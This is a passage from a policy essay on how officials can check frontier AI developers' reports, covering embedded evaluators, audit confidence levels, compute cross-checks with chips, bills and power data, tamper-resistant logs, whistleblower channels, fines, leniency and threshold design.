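| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Apollo's team inside OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; conversations with some staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

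Apollo's agreement also limits how it can use those conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team abandoned a test because the scores were rising, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or careless remarks, but it makes staff less useful as witnesses to decisions that leave no written record.

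Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing. It studies what happens inside a running model, and its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but in most industries an auditor would have to disclose possible talks about a sale.

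Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks, but those supervisors don't need the bank's goodwill to stay.

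METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic and still has access, which is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer without being shut out. But Anthropic has had good reason to tolerate criticism so far, because METR has agreed that the overall risk was low. A developer will have more reason to end access when an evaluator concludes that a profitable model is too dangerous to use. A contract could help by guaranteeing access for a fixed period and allowing the evaluator to announce if the company ends it early, but only a legal right of access would completely remove the evaluator's dependence on the company.

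In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR puts more weight on what evaluators publish. Cotra argues that developers' safety claims are usually too vague to verify, so an evaluator should gather new evidence and publish as much of it as possible instead of delivering a verdict. Other scientists could then judge the evaluator's work, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Publishing the evidence would help most with questions of interpretation. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie about what it saw, and redactions limit how much they can check.

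### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice comes closest to a duty to use outside testers. Signatories must test a model for systemic risks themselves and also have qualified, independent evaluators test it. They can skip the outside testing if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. This second exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are scarce. The developer also still chooses the evaluator.

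The AI Act also allows an arrangement closer to the one in Gujarat. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, and appoint independent experts to do the work, if a provider's answers don't establish whether it complies or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. Those experts wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill for access. However, Article 92 doesn't provide for regular audits of every developer.

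California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to state in their transparency reports the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. As of January, New York's law had no mechanism for independent verification either. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit from 2026.

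### How sure an auditor can be

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a single system. The paper describes this level as current best practice and recommends it as the minimum for all leading models. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Limiting it to them would spare smaller firms the cost.

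Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues write that the top two levels aren't yet feasible. METR's and Apollo's recent agreements seem to move towards the second level. So a clean audit in 2026 can make a false report less likely, but it can't rule out one from a developer that is trying to deceive its auditors. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain business if companies adopted its proposals, but its account of what auditors can't yet do does little to promote their services.

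Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions change. For example, if an auditor finds that a model can't complete a hacking task within 10 million tokens, that finding should lapse once the developer lets the model use 50 million.

Somebody also has to check the auditors. A public laboratory could repeat one audit in five without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But it couldn't simply pay auditors for matching its results, because two honest testers can get very different scores from the same model, and an auditor that would lose money by scoring higher than the laboratory might stop looking for better methods. It would make more sense to pay a bonus for the highest capability an auditor can demonstrate, because a repeatable success is hard to fake. The laboratory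 would first rerun the auditor's test from the saved records to confirm the score, and then try to beat it.

In Gujarat, an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. AI evaluators are not licensed, so a careless one risks mainly its reputation. Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms, with the power to disqualify auditors. They would also protect auditors that follow good practice from some legal claims. Even a careful auditor can miss a capability that someone else finds a month later. If every such miss could ruin it, an auditor might refuse the work or report every model as dangerous. A fairer rule would punish an auditor for skipping tests it claimed to have run, or for leaving out a result it had seen.

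## Cross-checking reports against other evidence

An auditor who works from a developer's own files can miss whatever the developer left out. A cross-check compares a report with evidence that the developer didn't produce or can't easily alter, such as a cloud provider's bill. To pass the check, a false report has to agree with that evidence.

Suppose a false compute total has a 40 per cent chance of visibly conflicting with each of three records. If the records are independent, the false total passes all three checks only 22 per cent of the time (0.6^3). But if all three rely on figures the developer supplied, they contain the same lie, and checking three is no better than checking one. Many records are only partly independent. Amazon and Google, for example, rent chips to Anthropic and also own shares in it, so they have less reason than an outsider to point out a discrepancy.

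Extra checks cause more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags an honest report 5 per cent of the time, an honest developer has a 14 per cent chance of at least one flag. A mismatch should therefore lead to questions for the developer rather than a penalty.

### Chips, bills and electricity

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because nobody can build advanced AI without it. Sales records show exactly how many chips a company bought, and cloud bills show exactly how many hours it rented. But these records don't show what the chips did, and they miss chips that changed hands illegally. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers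 of early 2026.

Data centres' power capacity gives a separate estimate of a developer's computing power. OpenAI disclosed a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, up from 400,000 a year earlier. The conversion depends on the mix of chips, because newer ones do more work per watt.

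Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's chip count from press reports of its cloud spending, $16 billion in 2025, and got a figure broadly similar to the one based on power. If the fleet grew at a steady rate during the year, it averaged about 900,000 chips, and $16 billion works out at about $2 per chip-hour, the same rent that DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. The agreement is reassuring, but the check is not fully independent because OpenAI supplied the power figure. Both methods probably miss the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add about 25 per cent to the total.

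Company-wide spending totals are too coarse to show whether one model crossed a threshold. A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million on H100s, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and a price of $2 an hour per GPU. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The run would be about 1.4 per cent of that quarter's bill, which is too small a share to identify from the total.

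### Checking one training run

Officials need records for a particular group of chips. Suppose a developer tells California that its new model used 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Purchase records show that it had 40,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for the 100 days before the model was finished. If the chips had run at full speed the whole time, they would have performed

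40,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds = 3.46 × 10^26 operations.

Real training is slower, and the developer probably used some of the chips for other work. The table shows how much these two unknowns matter.

| Case | Utilisation | Share of chip time spent on this model | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | 100% | 100% | 3.46 × 10^26 |
| High estimate | 45% | 90% | 1.40 × 10^26 |
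| Middle estimate | 40% | 75% | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| Low estimate | 30% | 50% | 5.2 × 10^25 |

The reported figure and the threshold both fall within the plausible range, so the check can't show which side of the threshold the true figure is on. Even the physical limit is uncertain, because chips like these run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers.

An upper limit is more useful for detecting exaggeration than concealment. If the records covered all of a developer's machines, a claim that it had completed a run of 10^27 operations on these chips would have to be false. To detect an understated figure, officials need a lower limit, which requires ruling out other uses of the chips.

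More detailed records can narrow the range. If the cloud provider's schedule shows that this model took between 85 and 90 per cent of the chip time, the range becomes 8.8 × 10^25 to 1.40 × 10^26, and the reported figure is just below it. If the engineers' logs also show utilisation of 38 per cent, the range is 1.12 to 1.18 × 10^26. Officials could then ask about the missing 3 × 10^25 operations. The developer might have a good answer, for example that they belonged to a discarded run that it didn't think it legally had to count.

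A developer might also divide its work among providers so that none of them sees a large run. Seferis and Fist studied this tactic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, using assumptions about cloud providers' capabilities that they considered realistic. They are optimistic about detecting it.

### Making logs harder to alter

A developer's training logs are the most precise record of compute, but the developer controls them. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement of compute thresholds relies on self-reporting because there is no technical method for verifying training. They argue that cryptography could provide one. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that a statement about its training is true without revealing the code or data behind it.

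A simpler approach is to stop developers from rewriting their logs later. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which devices on the network record evidence of what the chips are doing. The developer keeps this evidence but gives the inspector a signed hash of it, a short code that will no longer match the record if anyone alters it. The inspector can later demand a random selection of the original records, which the developer must enter into a secure computer that both sides trust. That computer releases only the information that both sides agreed in advance it could release.

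If 1 per cent of the records are false, an inspector who opens 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one false record. The hashes don't help if the original record was wrong or incomplete, so the system collects evidence from the network instead of relying on what the developer writes down.

Electric current can provide similar evidence. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used an external coil to record the current flowing into an AI chip for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training a model or running one. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to current from the permitted work, idling and running models, so that it would flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training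 alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once. The monitor also relies on comparing a chip's activity with a recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss training without any sign of a fault, so an inspector would need to supervise the recording. The method identifies the kind of work a chip is doing, but it doesn't measure how many operations the chip performs or how good the resulting model is.

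### Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme

According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), an auditor has to confirm both that the developer used the visible chips as it claims and that it has no hidden chips elsewhere. Logs help mainly with the first task, and purchase and electricity records with the second.

The most detailed plan for such disclosures so far comes from Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want developers to slow down by moving compute away from research that makes AI more capable, and the disclosures would let outsiders see whether a company had done so. The process has four steps:

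1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who or what started it, when it ran, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. Research jobs also need a record of their code and data.
2. AI systems and staff classify each job by whether it could improve capabilities, convert different chips to a common unit and estimate how much compute was idle. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
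3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research, 19 per cent on serving customers, 4 per cent on checking for misuse and 4 per cent on other research. Another 7 per cent is idle.

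The sample is weighted towards projects that use a lot of compute, so it is more likely to include a large misclassified project than a small one. If projects accounting for 10 per cent of the supposedly harmless compute were really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If the share were 2 per cent, the chance would fall to 45 per cent. To detect the error, readers would also have to recognise the misclassified project from its description.

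Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on capabilities research would put companies under strong pressure to get round it. They worry mainly that companies could use unlogged machines or do capabilities research under another label. Both can happen without an outright lie, and leaders may not know what their own staff are doing. Dean and Larsen estimate that, with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure.

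Nobody has tested this estimate on a real company. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they aren't very confident in any particular detail. They also discuss a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research. If the 6 per cent is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21. The estimate would then be accurate enough to tell a company at 15 per cent from one at 64, but not to settle a dispute about a small breach of the cap.

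Dean and Larsen suggest that a company first publish the figures in its SB 53 safety framework, and later in its financial disclosures, where a false figure would carry more liability. They expect this to make chief executives check the numbers more carefully before signing.

Anthropic has already published some figures of this kind. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how the company divides its compute. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic chose that single week itself, so it may not be typical, just as air readings taken only on scheduled days may not be. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will monitor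 such figures, which would make them less of a self-report and bring them closer to Dean and Larsen's scheme.

### Government tests and public use

People who try a model can provide evidence to check its developer's claims about capability. Suppose a developer reports that its model completes a hacking task on 10 per cent of attempts, and a government laboratory sees it succeed in five attempts out of ten. If the true rate were 10 per cent, only about one in 600 sets of ten attempts would go that well, so the difference is more likely to come from better prompting or a larger token budget than from luck. The laboratory should therefore repeat the developer's test exactly before trying to improve on it. If the score is still far higher under the developer's own conditions, the developer should explain the discrepancy.

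Government testers usually have little time and see only the models a developer gives them. The public has much more time. If a model can do something only once in 100,000 attempts, a laboratory that makes 1,000 attempts will probably miss it, but millions of users will eventually see it. Public use also reveals exaggeration quickly, because customers notice when a product can't do what its advertisements promised.

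Users who report a capability may have invented the result, omitted how much help they gave the model, or used a version that the developer has since changed. An authority should therefore ask for a saved transcript and reproduce the result. Public use also reveals a dangerous capability only after release, and it provides no evidence about models kept inside the company.

### Comparing what investors and regulators read

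Officials can compare a listed company's safety report with its prospectus or its annual and quarterly reports. They first have to check that both documents cover the same model version and date and use the same definitions. They can then look for specific facts that appear in one document but not the other.

| What investors read | What the safety regulator reads | Reason to ask questions? |
|---|---|---|
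| A model completed a difficult hacking task | The same version can't do such tasks | Yes, starting with the tools and token budget |
| An unreleased model already speeds up the company's research | The summary of internal risk mentions no such model | Yes |
| The company's AI broke into another firm's systems | No incident report | Yes, though the law may not have required one |
| Research compute costs rose from $1 billion to $4 billion | Training compute stayed the same | Yes, with a request for an itemised account |
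| Future AI could be catastrophic without safeguards | The current model poses a low risk | No, because the statements are about different systems |
| The company expects its next model to lead the market | The current model is below a danger threshold | No, until the next model exists |

When a developer's costs look too high for the training compute it reported, officials should ask for an explanation before accusing it of misreporting. Experiments, failed runs and generated data can use billions of dollars' worth of compute without adding much to the final model's training total. A list of these uses may account for the mismatch. Otherwise, officials have found a gap in either the developer's accounts or its compute report.

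Accountants check the financial side of this comparison, and a company that invents costs to match a false compute figure also risks a securities case. But they only check that the company spent the money, and don't assess whether it describes its model accurately. Claims about capability in a prospectus get much less scrutiny than the numbers in the accounts.

The comparison works only for companies that sell securities to the public. A mismatch may concern both the safety regulator and the securities regulator. A safety official who suspects that a company misled investors must be able to tell the securities regulator, but confidentiality rules may prevent this unless lawmakers allow it.

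### Who can report a false report

Documents can show that two figures differ, but an employee may be able to explain why. Employees exposed more of the corporate frauds discussed above than auditors did, and often lost their jobs for doing so. The table compares the whistleblower channels that California and the EU have set up for AI with one that members of Congress have proposed.

| Channel | Who is covered | What they can report | Protection |
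|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Ban on retaliation, with a right to sue |
| The EU AI Office's online tool | People with a professional link to a model provider | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Encrypted, anonymous contact; a ban on retaliation under EU whistleblower law since 2 August 2026 |
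| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and serious dangers or security weaknesses | Reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel and to tell them every month what the company is doing about their report. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of employees' reports.

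Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The narrow definition is a serious problem for the reports discussed here, because the person most likely to notice a false compute total is an engineer who runs the chips or an accountant who pays for them. Neither is covered, since neither has the job of managing catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law may still protect them if they tell an authority about a suspected breach of SB 53. It is less likely to help if they report a danger that breaks no law, or if they are contractors. "Illusion" therefore seems too strong for safety staff, who gain new rights, but fair for many of the people who handle the evidence.

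The EU's law covers a wider group, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. But most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, and the law's ban on retaliation may be hard to enforce for someone with an American contract.

None of the three channels pays people who come forward, whereas the SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. An employee could therefore receive a large award for proving that a developer exaggerated to investors, but no reward for proving that it understated a danger in its reports to California. Someone who did the latter would also probably find it hard to get another job in such a small industry.

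### Better methods at the same compute

A model's capability can grow a great deal while every physical record still agrees with an honest report. Suppose a developer trains one model with 5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and another with the same amount in 2027. If efficiency improves sixfold over that year, the second model is about as good as one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would have been. The chips, bills and electricity use would look the same for both.

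Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations shows that this is already a practical problem. backslashN calls it bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposed agreement, Plan A, would let developers publish better training methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If those methods let a smaller, unmonitored cluster produce a dangerous model, the plan would lose its main safeguard. Inspectors could monitor smaller clusters, but they would have to watch many more of them and keep lowering the size threshold.

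Records of compute can show how much effort a company puts into finding better methods, which is one reason Lifland wants developers to disclose how they divide their compute. The records can't show whether the effort succeeded, because an experiment that uses little compute might produce a larger improvement than one that uses a lot.

Finding out what a model can do still requires testing it. Pre-training loss would reveal some improvements in method but, as Kaplan notes, not those from reinforcement learning. Even evaluators with extensive internal access struggle to measure progress. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it.

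## Penalties, leniency and the shape of the threshold

Better evidence makes an authority more likely to catch a false report, but deterrence also depends on what the developer would lose. Under the honesty condition, the chance of a sanction multiplied by this loss must exceed the gain from lying. Several laws and bills now set maximum fines, which can be used as the loss in this condition.

### What the fines can deter

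Suppose a developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion would gain $100 million by hiding a capability and so delaying official scrutiny for six months. The table shows how likely the largest possible fine would have to be to outweigh that gain. It assumes a single violation, no mistaken sanctions and no damage to the developer's reputation, and that the developer keeps the gain even if fined.

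| Law or bill | Maximum fine for false or missing information | Maximum for this developer | Chance of a sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The same as New York | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
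| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 17 per cent |
| Schatz-Warner bill, not yet law | $250,000 per violation per day | $45 million after 180 days | Even certainty is not enough |

The state figures come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, from the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) and from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion takes in $1 million, the amount of California's fine, about every 26 minutes. If the chance of a sanction is 30 per cent, that fine deters only lies that gain the developer less than $300,000. The developer in an earlier example saved more than that, $1.5 million, by running a superficial test instead of a thorough one.

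Repeating a false statement may increase the total penalty. If a court counted the same falsehood in four quarterly summaries and a transparency report as five violations, the maximum in California would be $5 million. SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its fines apply only to those with revenue above $500 million.

Legislators originally wanted larger fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million before passing the law, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximum from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even those fines would have been smaller than a gain of $100 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes an earlier bill with fines of up to 10 per cent of a model's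 compute cost, and 30 per cent for repeat violations. For a training run that cost $140 million, those fines would have been up to $14 million and $42 million.

The EU's fine is the only one in the table that could plausibly deter this lie. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it applies to providers that intentionally or negligently give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* shows that a lower ceiling, 1 per cent of turnover, covers false information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk products. Christoph misapplies that ceiling to failures to answer the Commission's requests.

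The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, and it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. If it fined this developer $150 million, a quarter of the maximum, the chance of a sanction would have to exceed 67 per cent. If six months without scrutiny were worth $1 billion, even the full fine would be too small.

Daily fines are a suitable penalty for a lie meant to cause delay, because they grow for as long as the lie lasts. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced their bill on 24 September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A fine of $250,000 a day would reach $182.5 million after two years, and the developer would then lie only if it thought the chance of a sanction was below about 55 per cent. This assumes that the fine runs from the day of the false report. If it ran only from the day an official ordered a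 correction, a developer that complied within a week would owe less than $2 million.

Another Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for releasing a covered model without taking part in federal testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this fine as high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That is doubtful for a developer that takes in about $55 million a day. The bill would also prohibit the release, and that ban would probably hurt much more than the fine.

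### What Volkswagen paid

Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each of the 590,000 cars. That was a little under 2 per cent of the group's worldwide revenue for 2016, so a fine on the same scale would be within the EU's limit on fines for AI developers. A separate settlement in 2016 cost Volkswagen up to $14.7 billion more, mostly to buy back cars and compensate their owners. A false capability report would have no obvious equivalent to that compensation, because customers rarely overpay for a model that is more capable than its maker admits.

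The possible fine did not deter Volkswagen. By the time the company confessed, American law allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 per car, or about $22 billion for 590,000 cars. Volkswagen's supervisors presumably thought detection unlikely. If they had put the chance at 2 per cent, a $22 billion fine would have deterred them only if they expected to gain less than about $440 million, or $750 per car, by cheating.

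### Why larger fines have limits

Courts may demand stronger proof before they approve a fine that could cripple a company. If doubling a fine from $600 million to $1.2 billion cut the chance of catching the developer and winning in court from 20 to 8 per cent, the expected penalty would fall from $120 million to $96 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act. In a competition case, the European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and an EU court annulled the fine in 2022.

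Larger fines also make a wrongful sanction more costly for an honest developer. The EU's requirement of intention or negligence and California's good-faith exception protect against wrongful sanctions, but developers that lie can use the same defences.

Larger fines also make it worth spending more on concealment. Suppose the developer in the table has a 30 per cent chance of paying $600 million. Honesty is better because the expected penalty of $180 million exceeds the $100 million gain from lying. But if the developer could halve its risk by spending $5 million on hiding the evidence, lying would cost it $95 million on average, which is less than the gain. Spending that $5 million would make no sense if the fine were only $1 million. A fine well above $600 million would make honesty the better choice again, but it would also justify more elaborate concealment.

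Raising the chance of detection avoids some of these drawbacks. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Wilson Sonsini. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the result. It also makes large developers help pay the state's cost of administering the law, so enforcement would depend less on the state's budget. The audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements, so it is more likely to find a missing document than a weak test.

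### Sanctions other than fines

The EU can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer in the table earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a 90-day withdrawal of all its models would cost it about $1 billion in sales. Even if all of those sales are counted as a loss, the chance of withdrawal would have to exceed 10 per cent to outweigh the $100 million gain. But withdrawal also harms customers who rely on the models, which gives officials a reason to hesitate, and it has little effect on a model that a company uses only internally. Christoph notes that the Commission can instead accept a provider's promises to reduce a risk and make them legally binding. It is much easier to prove that a provider broke a specific promise than that it misjudged a capability.

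Warner's separate July bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). But according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the government could not block the release or compel the developer to fix what the tests found. The agency would therefore lack the power that finally made Volkswagen confess, the power to refuse a certificate.

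Fines on a company fall mainly on its shareholders, but a law that requires personal certification, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, can expose the person who signs a false report to prison. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison. An AI executive who had to certify that a model lacked a dangerous capability might refuse to sign even after careful testing, so the certificate should cover only facts the executive can establish.

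Consumer-protection law applies when a developer misleads its customers. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

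The FTC usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its main route to recovering customers' money. But it can put a company under an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated it. The FTC would find it hard to pursue a false statement that appears only in a confidential report to a state, because no customer saw it.

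Securities liability can be larger still. In the earlier prospectus example, an invented benchmark result exposed a company to $2 billion in claims. If the company gained $100 million by misleading investors, it would break even at a 5 per cent chance of paying the full $2 billion.

### Paying less for a confession

Authorities can also lower the penalty for developers that confess. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that an authority can do this without weakening deterrence if the reduced penalty is just below what a silent offender expects to pay.

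Suppose a developer gains $100 million by lying and, if it stays silent, has a 20 per cent chance of a $600 million fine. Staying silent then costs it $120 million on average. If the authority charges $110 million for a confession, a developer that has lied does better to confess, but it still loses money by lying because the reduced fine exceeds the gain. If the authority charged only $50 million, a developer could lie, confess and keep $50 million. Confessions also let the authority spend its time on developers that haven't confessed.

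The timing of a leniency offer matters as much as the amount. Suppose developers can wait until an investigation opens, then confess and pay a reduced penalty of $110 million. If the chance of an investigation is 20 per cent, a developer that lies expects to pay only $22 million, so lying becomes profitable again. The offer should therefore end, or become much less generous, once an investigation opens.

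The economist Arun Malik found in a 1993 model of pollution control that self-reporting lets a regulator inspect less often but may require it to punish more often. If 100 firms break a rule and inspectors catch 20, the regulator has 20 cases to handle, but if all 100 confess, it has 100. Handling the extra cases costs little when the penalty is a standard payment, but a lot when each case needs negotiations between lawyers.

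The best field evidence on leniency comes from American environmental law. Since 1995 the EPA has waived or reduced the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation, promptly disclose it and correct it. It can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report their violations if they had recently faced enforcement, which suggests that leniency works best alongside a real threat of detection. In a 2011 study, they found that facilities that reported violations and committed to policing themselves complied better afterwards. Facilities that volunteer may differ from others in ways the data don't show, so leniency may not explain all of the improvement.

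Leniency would suit AI particularly well when a developer reports a low score in good faith and later finds a better way to test the model. The developer should pay little or nothing for correcting that report, since a fine would discourage it from looking for better tests. SB 53 lets developers amend an incident report, but neither it nor Article 101 offers a lower fine for confessing. The EU followed OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures with formal requests, so other developers may conclude that coming forward brings more questions and no clear reward.

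### Auditing past offenders more often

An authority with few inspectors and low fines can concentrate on developers it has already caught. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used this idea to explain why many American firms obeyed pollution rules despite rare inspections and small fines.

Suppose honest reporting costs a developer $10 million a year and the maximum fine is $8 million. The developer would rather lie even if an audit were certain. Now suppose the authority gives most developers a 25 per cent chance of being audited each year, but moves any it catches lying to a strict group, which it audits every year. A developer leaves the strict group after one honest report.

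- If the developer always reports honestly, it pays $10 million a year.
- If it always lies, it ends up in the strict group and pays $8 million a year.
- If it lies in the ordinary group and is honest in the strict one, it spends an average of four years in the ordinary group, pays one fine, and then spends $10 million on an honest report. That comes to $18 million over five years, or $3.6 million a year.

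The third strategy costs the developer least, so it reports honestly one year in five even though the fine is always smaller than the gain from lying. Auditing the ordinary group more often would make it report honestly more often, up to a point. If the chance of an audit rose above 80 per cent, returning to the ordinary group would no longer be worthwhile, and the developer would lie every year. Targeting therefore makes a weak fine more effective, but not as effective as a strong one.

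The EPA uses a similar system for air pollution, with closer scrutiny and higher fines for repeat offenders. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated in 2020 that if the EPA treated every violation alike but kept total fines the same, pollution damage would rise by 164 per cent. The figure comes from a model fitted to data on industrial plants, not from an experiment.

Targeting would be harder in AI because there are few developers and none has a proven record of false capability reports. An authority could start with lesser signs, such as missing summaries, late incident reports or compute figures that don't match a cloud provider's bills. A voluntary confession shouldn't put a developer in the strict group, because that would cancel the benefit of leniency.

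### One line or several

The gain from a false report depends partly on the design of the rule. If every duty begins at 10^26 operations, a developer just above that line can avoid all of them by using slightly less compute or by slightly underreporting what it used.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations, and any run above 10^26 triggers duties that cost $10 million. Cutting the run to 10^26 would make the model slightly worse and lose the developer $2 million in sales, but it would avoid the duties, for a net saving of $8 million. If the cost of the duties instead rose evenly from nothing at 5 × 10^25 operations to $10 million at 1.5 × 10^26, the same cut would save only $0.5 million in duties, so the developer would do better to train the model as planned.

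The gradual rule also makes small lies less valuable. Reporting 0.99 × 10^26 instead of 1.05 × 10^26 would save $0.6 million, compared with $10 million under the single line. To escape the duties altogether, the developer would have to report less than half the true figure, and that lie would be much easier to detect. But a smaller developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations, and previously owed nothing, would now spend $3 million.

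The table compares this approach with three others.

| Design | Effect on the temptation | Cost to small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated duties | Less to gain from staying just below any one step | New, lighter duties for some firms that now have none |
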